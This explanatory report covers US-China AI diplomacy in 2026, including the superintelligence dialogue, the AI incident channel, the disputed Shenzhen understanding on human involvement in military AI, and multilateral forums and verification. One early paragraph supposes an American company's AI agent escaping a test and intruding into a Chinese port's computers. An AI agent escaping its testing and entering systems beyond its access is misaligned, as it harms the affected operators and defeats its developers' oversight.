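American and Chinese officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but nothing visible followed. The Trump administration revived the idea around the president's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss "guardrails", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). Domino Theory reported that he also spoke of a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China confirmed the following week that there would be a dialogue but did not explain how it would work. In DigiChina's Stanford forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and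 what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published a list of results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*).

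Apart from the name, the two versions are nearly identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and China expected it "in" November. The two governments promised only to talk, but having the promise in both official texts is an advantage because neither can later deny having made it.

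Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers that run a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American addresses. The American government may know nothing until the company calls, and no published rule sets a deadline for Washington to then notify Beijing.

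Even a prompt call might not convince the Chinese side, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The Chinese side would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, and a way to shut the agent down. The company might not want to hand these over, since they could reveal how its systems work.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree what to report until 1971, when each accepted a duty to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel does not yet have an agreed list of what to report. A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

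The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but they have not yet done so. In a military emergency, the memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because officers would be able to talk to each other.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen and what they wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had made an important agreement on military AI. Some of the claims that came out of the day are much better supported than others.

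| Claim | Who made it | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | No official text from the talks |
| The two countries will have "minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports of the talks | No list of guardrails |
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi | China's official account, as Xi's own view |
| The three powers will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks | Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin | A joint declaration |

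Bessent gave two versions of the agreement between Trump and Xi, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the other, no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

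The second version would change almost nothing, because a general already orders every major operation. A general who sent out a thousand drones to find their own targets would count as a human being involved. The opening words of the first version go much further. If they meant that a person must approve each target, they would rule out many of the autonomous weapons that both countries are developing. But "involved" is a weak word, and Bessent did not explain it. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, TechRadar).

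China's account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That passage does not mention weapons or military decisions. The article reports what "the two sides agreed" separately from Xi's remarks, and the only agreement it lists is an action plan for relations in general. If China had regarded military AI as settled, the article would have been an obvious place to say so.

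China has neither confirmed nor denied the Shenzhen understanding. Official accounts of such meetings are selective, and Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include armies. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is at most a shared principle, and so far it rests on one American official's account.

The "guardrails" are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest without going into what it meant. One side uses the word for all AI, while most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. Guardrails on superintelligence would therefore cover even a faulty translation program under the first definition, but no product now on sale under the second.

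Putin joined the Chinese and U.S. leaders for the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, and does not mention AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

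The fourth point could easily have included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, and two of the three countries had already accepted one. Nobody has said whether anyone proposed it. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, offered a likely reason for the omission in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026), saying that China's priority was to steer the meeting away from specifics.

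The three powers already discuss nuclear risks with Britain and France in the P5 process, which began in 2009 and led in January 2022 to a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. They could discuss AI in early warning in the new three-way dialogue. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

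### The declaration and summits on military AI

The most detailed promises about military AI are in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which neither China nor Russia has joined. The United States launched it in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. They pledged to review the legality of new systems, test them for clearly defined uses, train operators to understand their limits, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

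This is a political commitment, because the states said they would carry out these measures. It has no reporting requirement, and each government judges its own performance. The United States removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from the February version before states endorsed the text in November. More states may have signed as a result, but the declaration lost its most specific restriction.

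The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) to bring governments, companies and researchers together. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported the call to action at the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, also endorsed the "blueprint" of the Seoul summit in September 2024.

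At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom signed. The United States, China and Russia did not. The text's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible rules but none wants to accept limits that its rivals ignore.

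The summits have therefore become more detailed as they have lost the states that matter most. They can still help the remaining countries. A Dutch or South Korean officer buying targeting software now has a list of questions to ask the supplier, and allies that test their systems the same way can more readily trust each other's results. But most of the signatories are allies that were unlikely to fight each other. The American refusal also makes it unclear how far the United States still supports its own 2023 declaration.

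### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the G20

The membership problem is almost reversed in the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where China and Russia take part but the United States objects. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although its members can only report on evidence and may not tell governments what to do.

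The UN scheduled the first session of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue's main product is a summary by the two states that chair it. The dialogue and the scientific panel therefore belong at the level of talks, and neither deals with military AI. Their work could still make firmer agreements easier. For example, the US and China could use the panel's terms to define an "AI incident" for their channel and avoid arguing over whose definition to adopt.

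The United Kingdom plans to take up AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, as do India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and the group is small enough for its members to negotiate a text in one room. In Osaka in 2019, the members, including all three powers, endorsed a set of AI principles that are voluntary and concern civilian uses.

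A British presidency of the G20 would have to work by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a text. The G20 mainly discusses the economy, so it is unlikely to agree on rules for weapons. A political commitment to report serious accidents with advanced AI might be possible. It would concern companies more than armies, and both Altman and Bengio asked the Council for something like it in September.

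### Why so little binds

On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that its bad elements needed careful management, then said the United States would oppose rules that stifled it. Reports differ on how he described those rules. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing the press pool, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation". A Turkish report, Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes him as opposing global rules.

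"Robust" would cover American law as well as treaties, while "globalist" would allow national rules and perhaps a deal between two governments. "Globalist" fits better with what his administration does, since it rejects governance by international bodies but negotiated the incident channel directly with China. Under either reading, an AI treaty run by the UN is ruled out for now. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which has not approved a major nuclear arms-control treaty since 2010.

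The American position has a serious argument behind it, because the country that leads in a technology gives up the most when everyone accepts the same limit and gains little if others cheat. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, his government had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the leaders left open.

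China has the opposite reason for caution, because a freeze would keep it behind. It takes the same view of limits on nuclear weapons, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, said China had avoided three-way nuclear talks that it regards as unfair, according to Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*. China might consider a cap on AI computing power just as unfair.

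China prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where it has many supporters among developing countries, so its proposals get wide backing, though they have no legal force. Its support for open models also conflicts with the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent wanted. To accept that protocol, China would have to restrict a policy that wins it friends and customers. American companies publish open models too, so the protocol would also meet resistance in the United States.

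Russia also resists, because it wants each state to decide for itself how people control its weapons. When the CCW met in November, Russia opposed even a mandate to negotiate. The United States and China could still make a useful agreement on the most advanced AI models without Russia, which does not build them. But an agreement on autonomous weapons without Russia would leave out one of the two armies that use drones most.

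Even if all three changed their minds, they would still have to check each other's software, which is much harder than counting missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, let each side make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Russia stopped taking part in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

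An inspector who examined a drone's computer would learn only what was on it that day. A thorough inspection would also show a rival how the drone recognises its targets, and so how to fool it. Human control is even harder to verify, because the record would show the same approvals whether an officer studied each target or simply approved them all.

Each army could keep sealed logs of who approved an attack and how long they took to decide, and give its rival a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. In a dispute, the army could open the log and its rival could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether it was accurate to begin with. Checks on the largest data centres are more likely to deter cheating, but they would hardly help with drones.

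### Whether weak agreements lead to strong ones

Defenders of the dialogues and declarations see them as first steps. They argue that firmer agreements become possible once officials have got to know each other, settled on terms and learned which promises the other side keeps.

The best precedent is European. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made a political commitment to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections on their own territory that they could not refuse. In 1990, 15 years after Helsinki, the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and allowed inspectors to verify compliance.

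The new Soviet leadership of the late 1980s probably did more to bring about the treaty than the practice of sending notices did. But when that leadership wanted an agreement, diplomats already had a forum, shared terms and a decade of experience with what armies were willing to reveal. Russia pulled out of the treaty in 2023.

Critics answer that a weak agreement can take the place of a strong one, because governments that have announced a success feel less pressure to do more. They can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or keeping biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, because the Soviet Union would not accept them. The Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. States spent years negotiating a way to check compliance, but the United States rejected the result in 2001, and the convention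 still has no inspectors.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, but states may not have given up anything by accepting it, because no treaty with inspections was available. It also made biological weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to wanting them. The convention is the closer parallel to AI because laboratory equipment, like a computer, can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. That is much of the reason inspection proved so hard.

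The Helsinki promise was legally weak but precise. A general who saw 30,000 troops moving without notice knew that the other side had broken its promise, and one who received notice had a small reason to believe the next promise. But only a fully automatic war would clearly breach the Shenzhen understanding, so keeping it will not build much trust.

The incident channel has better prospects because the two governments could define it precisely without a treaty or inspectors. They could promise to notify each other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from one country had broken into important systems in the other, and to each name an official required to answer the other's calls. The victim would often discover the intrusion itself, so it would soon know whether the other side had kept its promise. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
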